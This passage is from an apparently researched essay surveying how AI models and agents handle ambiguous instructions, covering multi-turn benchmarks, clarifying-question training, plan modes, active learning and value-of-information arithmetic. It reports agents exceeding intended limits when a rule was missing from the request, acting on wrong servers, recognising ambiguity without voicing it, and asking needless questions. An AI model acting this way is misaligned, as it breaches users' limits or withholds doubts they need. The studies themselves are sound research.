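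The study split 600 instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Another language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Splitting the instructions explains little of this drop, since models given all the pieces in a single list kept 95% of their original performance.

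Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The team ran each instruction ten times and measured a model's *aptitude* by its 90th-percentile score and its *unreliability* by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the piecemeal conversations, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. Models often gave a full answer before they had the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then kept building on that answer even after later messages contradicted it. The two reasoning models in the test, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

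Repeating the user's information helped somewhat. Laban and colleagues tested this with two OpenAI models on four of the tasks. The scores are averages out of 100.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
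| One piece per turn, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Even with everything repeated at the end, both models did much worse than when they saw the same list at the start. Their earlier answers were still in the conversation and seem to have misled them.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, and disagree about the cause. They separate working out what the user wants from doing it, so that the chance of a good response is the sum, over every possible intention, of P(response | intention) × P(intention | conversation). They think models are still good at doing the task but misjudge the intention. They argue that guessing early is sensible, because training rewards models for being helpful and users dislike endless questions. The problem starts when the user adds another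 detail without commenting on the guess, and the model takes this as agreement.

They also claim that larger models can't close the gap, because what the user left out isn't in the conversation. That is true of the first few turns. By the end of Laban's full-length conversations, though, the model had every piece, and it got nearly full marks when given the same pieces in a list. It still lacked a clear sign that its earlier guesses were wrong, since the simulated users supplied facts and rarely objected. Real users might object sooner, which would reduce the loss, but Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because users wander off the subject and may never supply some of the facts.

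Liu and colleagues address this with a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the first model acts on it. The second model follows rules drawn from earlier failures, such as assuming that a user who hasn't explicitly approved an answer is dissatisfied with it. They report that this recovered much of the lost performance. If users saw the rewritten instruction first, they could also check whether it matched what they meant.

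### Training for the whole conversation

Developers can also change what training rewards. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a response by how the conversation is likely to go after it, rather than by the response alone. The reward is the expected value of R(h, m, f | g), where *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the response, *f* the rest of the conversation and *g* the user's goal. The method estimates this value by having a simulated user who knows *g* continue the conversation for a few turns. R adds a score for success at the task to a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

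In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately writes code that also strips out common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks which method to use and how to handle errors. If task success is scored immediately, both responses get zero, because the first one's code is wrong and the second contains no code. Two or three turns later, the second response gets the higher reward because its questions have led to correct code.

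The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and compared it with the same model only told to ask clarifying questions. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance, from a low base. The share of programming problems solved rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of math problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions more often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

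Better evidence of practical value comes from a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and people finished 10.4% faster. People took longest with the assistant told to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". The trained model had a milder form of this fault, since one participant had to repeat information to it.

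### Agreeing on a plan before acting

Many programming agents now have a "plan mode", in which the agent agrees on a plan with the user before it changes anything. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026) built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel and tested it on 24 people who already knew how to use spreadsheets but weren't necessarily programmers. Each person did one task with plan mode and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a vacation from a table of destinations.

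The planning agent asked questions and then showed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, which the user could edit or run partway. If the user ignored a question, the agent made an assumption and showed it in the plan instead of asking again. In early trials, a single agent with instructions for both planning and editing sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while still planning, so the team gave planning to a separate agent with no editing tools.

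Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions. They stated about the same number of distinct requirements with planning as without, 6.5 on average against 6.4, but at different times. With planning, 37% of new requirements came in reply to questions and 10% came after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 1% and 35% without planning. Planning took longer, 10.4 minutes against 8.8, but people mostly preferred it. The finished spreadsheets had similar features, and people were about equally satisfied with them.

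Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw. The questions may have already established what people wanted, or people may not have read the plan closely. It's unclear from the counts which explanation is right. The study was also small, the team chose tasks that people could finish in about 15 minutes, and mistakes were easy to fix afterward. Agreeing on a plan should matter more when the agent's first attempt is hard to undo.

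### Finding out what one wants

People often discover what they want by looking at a result, but all these methods seem to assume that users already know exactly what they want and the system only has to extract it. One of Li's participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. Kumar and colleagues illustrate their tool with a woman called Khushi, who is making a household budget. She skips a question about charts because she has no opinion, but decides she wants a chart after reading the plan.

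The email case fits the idea of a hidden meaning fairly well. The user probably would have accepted .edu all along and forgot to mention it, so his rule was imperfect evidence of a preference he already had. Khushi's case is harder because she had no opinion about charts when the agent asked. A defender of the hidden-quantity view can say that the system should infer how she would react to a finished budget, and that this reaction was settled before she knew it. The Excel results somewhat support that reply, since asking questions brought out early many requirements that people otherwise stated only after seeing the agent's work. But the questions may also have created some of those requirements.

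The reply holds only if her reaction is the same whichever draft she sees first. Suppose a draft with a chart would make her want charts, while a draft without one would leave her content. Then what she ends up wanting depends partly on what the system shows her, and the system can't choose between the drafts by working out what she meant, because both would satisfy her.

A system designed for users who change their minds should show them something early and drop requirements they abandon. Current models have trouble handling such changes. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested frontier models in four domains on conversations in which the user clarifies, rejects or revises a request. The models did worse than when they received the equivalent request in a single message, and the gap could persist or widen in longer conversations.

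Showing the user an early result also works better for some tasks than for others. A system can draft a budget in minutes, and the user can easily discard it. The user who wants the world's cars pink could have the system paint one car first, and she might find that she dislikes the shade. But she wouldn't learn from one car what it is like to look for her own in a parking lot full of pink cars.

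## Noticing that an instruction has more than one meaning

A system told to paint the world's cars pink must notice that "car" could include vans or exclude them before it can ask which the user meant. If it assumes one meaning without noticing the other, it won't ask, and the user may not discover the misunderstanding until she sees a pink van.

### The tank classifier

In an old machine learning story, a neural network was supposed to spot enemy tanks hidden in a forest. It did very well, but its builders then realized that every photo with a tank had been taken on a sunny day and every photo without one on a cloudy day. The network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* treats the story as a fable, and its details change with the teller. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) repeats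 a version from a 1992 source in which the network had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It adds a similar case, heard from the researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs with remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

Every label in the tank story was correct, but the labels fit "contains a tank", "taken on a sunny day" and "bright picture" equally well. This is an inductive ambiguity, like whether "car" includes vans. Only reasonably simple rivals count, because some contrived concept, such as "one of these fifty photos", will always fit. The rivals don't have to be equally simple. Brightness is a much simpler concept than a tank, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will confidently pick brightness.

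In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label. A common strategy is to ask about cases near the boundary of its current best guess at the concept. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, the tank photos are all above 70 and the others are all below 40. The line could fall anywhere between 40 and 70, so the learner generates a gray image with a brightness of 55 and asks whether it shows a tank. The puzzled user says no. The learner tries brighter and brighter grays, and after five questions it has narrowed the line to within about one point.

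Although every answer was true, the learner will still report a tank whenever it sees an empty forest in sunshine. A photo of a tank on a cloudy day would have exposed the mistake, but the learner never asks about one because its concept already classifies that photo with confidence.

A person looking at the same photos might ask, "Do you mean tanks or sunny days?" To do the same, a system has to look for different concepts that fit the data, then ask a question whose answer shows which one the user means.

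### Searching for rival concepts

One way to find another possible meaning is to look for a *conservative* concept, which is fairly simple but includes as little as possible beyond the examples. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but so do the narrower rules "odd primes" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19".

| Rule | Includes 7? | Includes 9? | Includes 21? |
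|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | Yes | No | No |

A system that compares these rules doesn't need to ask about 7, but it should ask about 9 and 21. The rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" would be narrower, but it just lists the examples.

The examples are also more probable under the narrower rules. The prime rule has seven members, so if someone picks four at random, allowing repeats, the chance of getting 3, 5, 13 and 19 in that order is 1 in 2,401. Under the rule with nine members, the chance is 1 in 6,561. If the two rules were equally likely to begin with, the examples make the prime rule about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

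For the tank photos, a conservative concept would be "a tank in a bright picture". This concept and "bright picture" classify an empty sunny forest differently, so the system can ask the user about that case. A system can also use a conservative concept to decide what to do. After seeing twenty burritos, it would make the next one very similar to them, and nobody would have to show it a poisoned burrito labeled as a mistake. But every new case differs from the examples somehow, so a very conservative system would keep stopping to ask about differences that don't matter.

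Arbital also suggests excluding the concept the system has already learned and seeing whether it can learn a different one. With the tank photos, a programmer might adjust all the pictures to the same brightness and train again. If the new classifier still separates the two groups, it has learned a second concept to ask about. But it might be relying on sharp shadows, which are only another sign of sunshine, so the programmer would have to exclude those too. It is also unclear how to remove a less clearly defined concept than brightness from a network without damaging others.

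A system could also generate instances of its concept and compare them with the real examples. A system that had learned "bright picture" would produce random bright images, and a second network would try to tell them from the tank photos. The second network would succeed easily because the photos share something the generated images lack, which could equally be the tanks, the trees or the grain of the film. The comparison shows that the concept leaves something out, but the user still has to say whether it matters.

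Arbital's list ends by mentioning Gricean implication without explaining it. Presumably, someone who wanted to teach a system to detect brightness wouldn't have bothered to hide tanks in a forest.

Taylor and colleagues review more developed methods, most of which need the rival concepts to be available from the start. A Bayesian classifier, which assigns probabilities to its possible settings, could include a variable for how much light levels matter. It would then be unsure about any picture whose label depends on that variable. Ordinary neural networks don't do this by default and tend to be overconfident. Some active learners keep a set of plausible hypotheses and ask about examples that those hypotheses label differently. Such a learner would ask about an American tank in sunshine, so the failure in the tank story comes from querying around a single concept, not from active learning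 in general.

A stricter method, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), gives an answer only when all its remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. Suppose it has ten hypotheses, one of which is always right. Each question eliminates at least one of the others, so it needs at most nine questions and never makes a mistake. Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible labels that contains the true one about 95% of the time. An ambiguous picture would usually get both labels. But this allows about 50 errors in 1,000 cases, which is too many if a single error could be disastrous.

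These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Conformal prediction requires new cases to resemble the old ones, which could stop being true if the Soviets learned about the classifier and repainted their tanks. KWIK still works when the cases change, but researchers knew efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses. It also requires one hypothesis in the set to be correct. If the set contains "bright" and "high contrast" but not "tank", all the hypotheses can give the same wrong answer, and the system won't ask. The delivery robot that drove past the school had the same problem.

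### Noticing and wanting to ask

A commenter on Arbital's article thinks the missing part is motivation, and doubts that the difficulty lies in noticing a second meaning. In the commenter's view, a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say when shown two ways of classifying a new picture, so it could work out that the person might have meant tanks. The commenter would build systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when to ask for clarification. Like Christiano's argument about task AIs, this relies on the system being able to predict what people would say.

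The reply is that the proposal may be circular, because a system that is still learning from examples what a "user" is, or what it means for a user to want something, can't use a finished understanding of users to check what it is learning. A further comment accepts this but adds that easier inferences could guide harder ones, as long as designers think carefully about how the process starts and how far to trust its lowest levels.

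The circularity worries me less for language models, which learn a lot about people before anyone gives them a task. They could still fail to use that knowledge, which experiments can test.

### From AmbiBench to agents

An early test resembled the tank story. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, by Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark in which each sentence has two features that could determine its label. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions an animal and an outdoor location, and the label could depend on either. People and models of the GPT-3 generation received some labeled examples and instructions that either named the feature or left it out.

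In AmbiBench, people were nearly perfect when the instructions named the feature, and the best model came close. When participants had to infer the feature from up to twenty examples, the best model did better than people but worse than an ideal learner. However, AmbiBench tests how well a model resolves an ambiguity, and it could not reward anyone for pointing out that a task was unclear. When a vague instruction and two examples did not settle which feature mattered, most participants guessed and scored about 50%.

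In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether programming agents can tell a complete bug report from an incomplete one. They had a language model rewrite 500 reports of real software bugs to leave out important details. An agent received either the original or the incomplete version and could question a simulated user. One prompt mentioned neutrally that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and another strongly encouraged it to ask. The table shows how often each model asked about a complete report and how often it failed to ask about an incomplete one.

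| Model | Needless questions (neutral) | Missed gaps (neutral) | Needless questions (strong) | Missed gaps (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama asked almost every time and Qwen never did, and both were right about half the time, no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time. The incomplete reports clearly lacked detail, so subtler gaps would presumably be harder to detect. However, the test covers only the first three turns, and an agent might notice a gap later, after reading the code.

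We therefore learn little from a high rate of asking unless we also know how often the system asks when nothing is missing. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to ask useful questions asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions, and decided correctly whether to ask for 84% of vague and clear instructions together. Methods with similar asking rates could differ a lot in accuracy.

Newer agents do ask, but how often depends heavily on the model and the task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from long tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97% of attempts at one set of tool-use tasks and 81% of attempts at a set of programming tasks. The figures were 73% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 50% and 0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Agents could infer some of the removed details, so they didn't always need to ask.

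Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could be especially misleading. Agents often assumed they knew which file the user meant, but they sometimes noticed when the detail was missing altogether.

The software around a model, called its harness, also affects how often the model asks for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses. They made the goal, the background information or the limits on the agent's actions vague or missing. On average, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs in three harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth.

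Missing limits were the hardest to notice. In one task, for example, the complete request forbade the agent to open certain material, and the altered request left that rule out. When limits were missing, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but kept within the intended limits in only 4.7% of runs, down from 98.7%. Such gaps escape notice because the agent can finish the job without the missing information, whereas a missing goal is more likely to stop it.

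Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found that agents maintaining computer systems often acted on the wrong target when an instruction left the target unclear. Like the tank network, an agent that picks one of two servers has everything it needs to proceed.

The user may not be able to spot the misunderstanding in the result either. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the surgery from the question, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the user wanted to know fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the tests, citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a reader checking the references would find nothing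 unusual.

Even with the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in only 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents asked in at most 2%. Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and carried on, but more often it showed no sign of noticing a gap in the question. Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that seemed unaware of the gap, perhaps because agents noticed mainly the worst gaps.

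People don't ask about every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that, in dialogues where one person directs another's work, people rarely questioned an unclear reference such as "that". They usually guessed, even though a misunderstanding could cause trouble later. So even with a good detector, a system would still have to decide whether the answer is worth interrupting the user.

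### Ambiguities that models recognize but don't raise

Most of these tests count a system as noticing an ambiguity only if its output mentions it. A system that recognized the ambiguity but didn't mention it would get the same result as one that missed it, so the tests can't settle the dispute about motivation.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested separately whether models recognize ambiguity and whether they ask about it. Ten models were given questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that requested clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses.

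That partly supports the commenter who blamed motivation. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness was a bias toward saying "ambiguous". The second prompt told them to answer directly, which discourages them from asking questions. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide their doubts because training rewards answers that people find helpful. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

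Other researchers look for signs of ambiguity inside the model. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models to detect questions that lacked needed information. A probe trained on one set of math problems also worked on another. Given one answerable and one unanswerable problem, it picked out the unanswerable one 77% to 97% of the time. *FinInteract* (2026) likewise found that models represent ambiguity in financial questions internally but still tend to answer without asking.

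A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Kamiński's probes for single questions failed to detect when the user had said enough in conversations that revealed a task piece by piece. New probes trained on conversations did well, but so did a program that only counted the user's words. The new probes may therefore have picked up patterns of wording rather than any grasp the model had of what was missing.

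### What agents gain from an answer

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured how much the user's answers help. They required agents to question the simulated user about incomplete reports, so the agents didn't have to notice the gap themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 then fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with complete reports, and Llama 3.1 fixed 54% as many. Sonnet's two figures of 89% measure different things. An agent that decides for itself whether to ask would lose some of this benefit by failing to ask.

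Pu and colleagues found large gains in some settings when agents could choose whether to ask the user. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78% of the incomplete tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts when a user was available, up from 47% without one. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked questions on the programming tasks and did not improve, but it had already solved 79% of them without help.

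Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking without answering their agents' questions. They assumed, generously, that any agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions. Success would then rise from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing limits, because agents so rarely asked about the limits.

Better detection may not help much if a model uses the user's answers badly. Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to decide when four smaller models had to ask a clarifying question. About 74% to 88% of the turns it picked lacked information, compared with 54% to 58% for random picks, but the models didn't reliably do better than when responding as usual. Replacing the probe with the correct labels raised their success rate by at most 8 percentage points, so most of the remaining loss came after the user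 had answered.

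## Deciding whether to ask and what to ask

A system that has noticed several gaps in an instruction must decide which ones are worth the user's time. According to Arbital's summary of the entry "Querying the AGI user", having an advanced system check things with its user probably brings some standard problems, such as deciding what to ask first and not manipulating the user. The first is partly a matter of calculation, because an answer is useful only if it could change what the system does.

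### What an answer is worth

In the off-switch game, the value of information was what the robot gained by waiting for the user's decision. The Stanford professor Ronald Howard invented the general theory in 1966, according to *The Value of Information in War*. For a question *q* with possible answers *a*, and actions *d* that the system could take, the value is

V(q) = Σ P(a) × max E[U(d) | a] − max E[U(d)]

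The sum runs over the possible answers, and each "max" picks the action with the highest expected utility. The first term is the expected utility if the system chooses after getting the answer, and the second is the highest expected utility it can get without asking.

Suppose a user says "Delete the old logs". The system is 90% sure she means log files more than a month old (reading A), but she might mean all the logs from a server she has replaced (reading B). Deleting the right files is worth +10, deleting the wrong ones −200, and doing nothing 0.

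1. Deleting under reading A is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and deleting under reading B is worth −179. Without asking, the system should do nothing, for a result of 0.
2. If it asks and she always answers correctly, it deletes the right files under either reading, for a result of 10.
3. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 0 = 10.

Now suppose she has a backup, so a wrong deletion loses only 5. Deleting under reading A has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and her answer would add only 1.5. The chance of a misunderstanding is 10% in both cases, so a rule like "ask whenever you are less than 95% sure" would make the system ask in both.

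People also misread questions and click the wrong button. If her answer is wrong 5% of the time and a wrong deletion again counts as a loss of 200, the calculation is as follows.

| Her answer | How often she gives it | Chance that it is right | Best response | Contribution to the expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 86% | 99.4% | Delete under reading A | 7.55 |
| "B" | 14% | 67.9% | Don't delete | 0 |

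Asking is now worth 7.55. After the answer "B", the system still shouldn't delete anything, because reading B was so unlikely at first that about a third of "B" answers are slips. Asking a second time would be worth about 3.2 if her mistakes were independent, but they may not be, since a question that confused her once could easily confuse her again. Showing her the list of files would be a better second check.

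A user who has answered "B" may be annoyed when nothing happens, and her annoyance is justified if the system's 90% estimate was wrong. The calculation depends on that estimate. A system that was 99% sure that reading A was correct would value deleting at 7.9 and the answer at only 2.1. If the true probability is 90%, deleting loses 11 on average.

### What a question costs

Asking interrupts the user, so the system should subtract the burden of the interruption from the value of the answer. If that burden is 2, the question about the logs is worth asking when there is no backup (10 − 2 = 8) but not when there is one (1.5 − 2 = −0.5).

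*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains when software should step in, using LookOut, a system that helped people schedule meetings. The explanation starts with the probability *p* that the user wants help. UBC lecture slides on LookOut give the expected utility of acting as *p* times the value of wanted help plus (1 − *p*) times the value of unwanted help. The system compares this with doing nothing, and asking the user can be a third option.

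Suppose creating a calendar entry is worth +10 if the user wants it and −10 if not, while asking first is worth +7 and −2 in those two cases. Doing nothing is worth 0. The system should then do nothing when the probability *p* that the user wants the entry is below 22%, ask when *p* is between 22% and 73%, and create the entry when *p* is higher. If unwanted entries became more harmful, the upper threshold would rise and the system would ask more often. If questions became more annoying, the range in which it asks would shrink from both ends.

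How much a question burdens the user also depends on timing. Microsoft's web page about the LookOut project, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes the system as able to decide when to start a dialogue and to find the best moment to intervene. When an agent will work alone for hours, a question at the start is little trouble for the user, who is still at the keyboard. But the agent has the least information then, and it may find the answer itself by investigating. In the log example, it might discover that the replaced server left no logs, which would make the question pointless.

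The system can also avoid the need to ask by making a mistake less harmful. Moving the files to a holding folder for a month makes a mistake reversible, which might cut the loss from 200 to 5 and the value of an answer from 10 to 1.5. The user can then correct the system if she notices a missing file within the month.

### Choosing between questions

When an instruction has many possible meanings, the system needs a question whose answer helps tell them apart. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) chose questions by *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

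Suppose 20 candidate programs all fit what the user has said, and each is equally likely to be what she wants. A yes-or-no question that divides them 10 and 10 gains one bit of information. One that divides them 18 and 2 gains only 0.47 bits, because the answer will usually rule out just two programs. Questions with more possible answers can gain more. Listing all 20 programs and asking which she wants gains the most, 4.3 bits, but she would have to read them all, so Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend questions with few answers that divide the candidates evenly.

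Their method repeats these steps:

1. The language model writes a set of different solutions that fit the instructions so far.
2. It writes several possible questions.
3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. It asks the user the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.
5. It adds the user's answer to the instructions.

The method therefore relies on the model's skill at writing solutions, which the team expected to be better than its skill at thinking of good questions. They first tested the method on a guessing game in which the model could ask ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The model then ranked ten guesses, scoring 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it was missing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.2 with the method and 4.9 when it asked the question that seemed best. GPT-4o mini scored 6.8 and 5.5, but it did nearly as well, at 6.6,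 when it wrote five questions and picked one by its own judgment.

The method treats every candidate as equally likely. When the team used the models' own probabilities instead, scores fell to 4.1 and 6.0, apparently because the models gave some animals higher probabilities for reasons unrelated to the player's choice. Similarly, in the log example, a system's 90% estimate might reflect what most people mean by "old logs" rather than what this user means.

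In the second test, the model wrote programs. It could propose a test case for the user to confirm or reject (a closed question), or give an input and ask what the program should output (an open question). The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions. "First" means the model asked the first question it produced, and "selected" means it asked whichever of five questions best divided its candidate programs.

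| Model and set of problems | Closed, first | Closed, selected | Open, first | Open, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HumanEval (simpler) | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, HumanEval | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, APPS (harder) | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, APPS | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Selection helped GPT-4o mini less than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on the simpler problems, but more on the harder ones. Kobalczyk and colleagues' claim that selection helps more capable models less is therefore true only of the simpler problems. Scores in all four rows were much higher than before any questions, when they were about 32% to 36% on APPS. Some of that improvement has little to do with ambiguity, since a worked example also helps a model solve a problem that was already clear.

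In the programming test, a correct reference program stood in for the user, so answers were always truthful and immediate, and fatigue wasn't a factor. The method also doesn't decide whether to ask or when to stop. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a penalty for asking a question but treat it as constant in their experiments.

Information gain also doesn't account for the stakes. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to the user wanting its report on the deleted logs as a table or as a list. Asking about the format would gain one bit, while asking which logs she means would gain only 0.47 bits. If she would be happy with either format, the answer about the format is worth nothing and the answer about the logs is worth 10. An agent could use information gain to find questions that separate the readings, but it should use the value of information to decide which ones are worth her time.

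### Doubts that matter only together

The value of information can mislead too, if the system considers one question at a time. Suppose the logs could be on either of two servers and from either of two months, with all four combinations equally likely. If the system learns only the server, it still has a 50% chance of deleting the wrong month's logs. The expected value of deleting is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 200 = −95, so it would do nothing. The same is true if it learns only the month. Each answer alone is therefore worth 0, but the two together are worth 10. A system that values the questions separately would ask neither, while one that uses information gain would count both as useful, because each answer rules out half the possibilities.

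A similar problem arises when a task has many details that are almost certain. Suppose there are 20, and the system is 98% sure of each. The chance that all 20 are right is only 67%. If the finished job is worth 10 when everything is right and −20 when anything is wrong, going ahead without asking is worth almost 0. Confirming one detail adds about 0.4, so if an interruption subtracts 1, no single question is worth asking, even though confirming all 20 details adds about 10.

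The system could therefore put all its assumptions in one message and let the user correct any that are wrong. If the effort of reading the list counts as 3, the value of the check is about 7. The Excel agent's plan mode did something similar by turning unanswered questions into assumptions that the user could see in the plan. But this works only if the user reads the list, which becomes less likely as the list grows.

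Batching questions into one message interrupts the user less often, but some of the questions may turn out to be unnecessary. If an agent asks both whether the user wants a chart and which colors it should use, the second question is irrelevant to a user who wants a table. Asking one question at a time avoids this, but the user has to come back for each one. The agent should therefore start with any question whose answer determines what else it needs to know, and batch questions about details that don't depend on each other.

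### A reading the system hasn't considered

The calculation is most misleading when the user's meaning isn't on the system's list. Suppose there is a 5% chance she means something else, such as only the logs in a test folder. The chance of reading A falls to 85.5% and of reading B to 9.5%. The system asks, "Do you mean the logs over a month old, or the ones from the old server?" A user who means the test folder may pick the first answer because it's closer to what she wants.

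After the answer "A", deleting under reading A now contributes 0.855 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −1.45 to the expected result, so the system shouldn't delete. Only the answer "B" is safe to act on, so the question is worth 0.95. If the system also offers "neither", and she uses it when it applies, the question is worth 9.5.

A system that doesn't consider a third reading will value its question at 10, become certain after hearing "A", and assign no value to further questions. Leaving some probability for "something else" at least prevents complete certainty, though the system has no obvious way to decide how much to leave.

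Generating more varied candidates also helps. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that asking the model for a "diverse and representative" set of animals produced samples that covered the possibilities better, especially when the sample was small. However, a system can't sample a meaning that depends on something only the user knows, so an open question like "Is there anything I should leave alone?" can be worth asking even when the system can't predict what it will learn.

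### Asking with a statistical guarantee

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tried to make a robot's decision to ask reliable even when the language model's confidence isn't. They used conformal prediction, the method that returns a set of possible answers. One of their robots received the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. It then went through these steps:

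1. A language model proposed four next actions, and the program added a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gave each choice a probability.
3. The robot kept every choice above a cutoff. If only one remained, it acted. If more than one remained, it asked a person to choose.

The team set the cutoff using 400 practice scenarios in which it had marked the right choice. For the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the cutoff should be roughly the probability that the right choice met or exceeded in 85% of those scenarios. A worse model gives the right choice lower probabilities, so the cutoff falls, more choices exceed it, and the robot asks more often. In the kitchen tasks, the robot needed help 86% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

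The guarantee requires that new cases resemble the old ones and that the person always helps correctly. It covers only the choice of action, so the robot can still fail to see an object or drop it. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed about three quarters of the tasks.

Small doubts also add up in tasks with several steps. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the whole sequence is right only about 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore scored each practice sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to the right choice at any step, and set the cutoff from those scores. With a target success rate of 75%, a robot sorting toy food completed 74% of its trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the steps. A simpler method that chose equally good plans asked in every trial and at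 72% of the steps.

The guarantee also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the cutoff in the log example is 0.2. Reading A has a probability of 0.9 and reading B 0.1, so only A passes the cutoff and the system deletes without asking. It will be right 90% of the time, which meets an 85% target, but lose 11 on average. A robot could also meet its target while putting the metal bowl in the microwave every time that choice came up, if such cases were rare enough. A designer could require a higher success rate for dangerous actions, but would have to identify them in advance.

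### Learning when to ask

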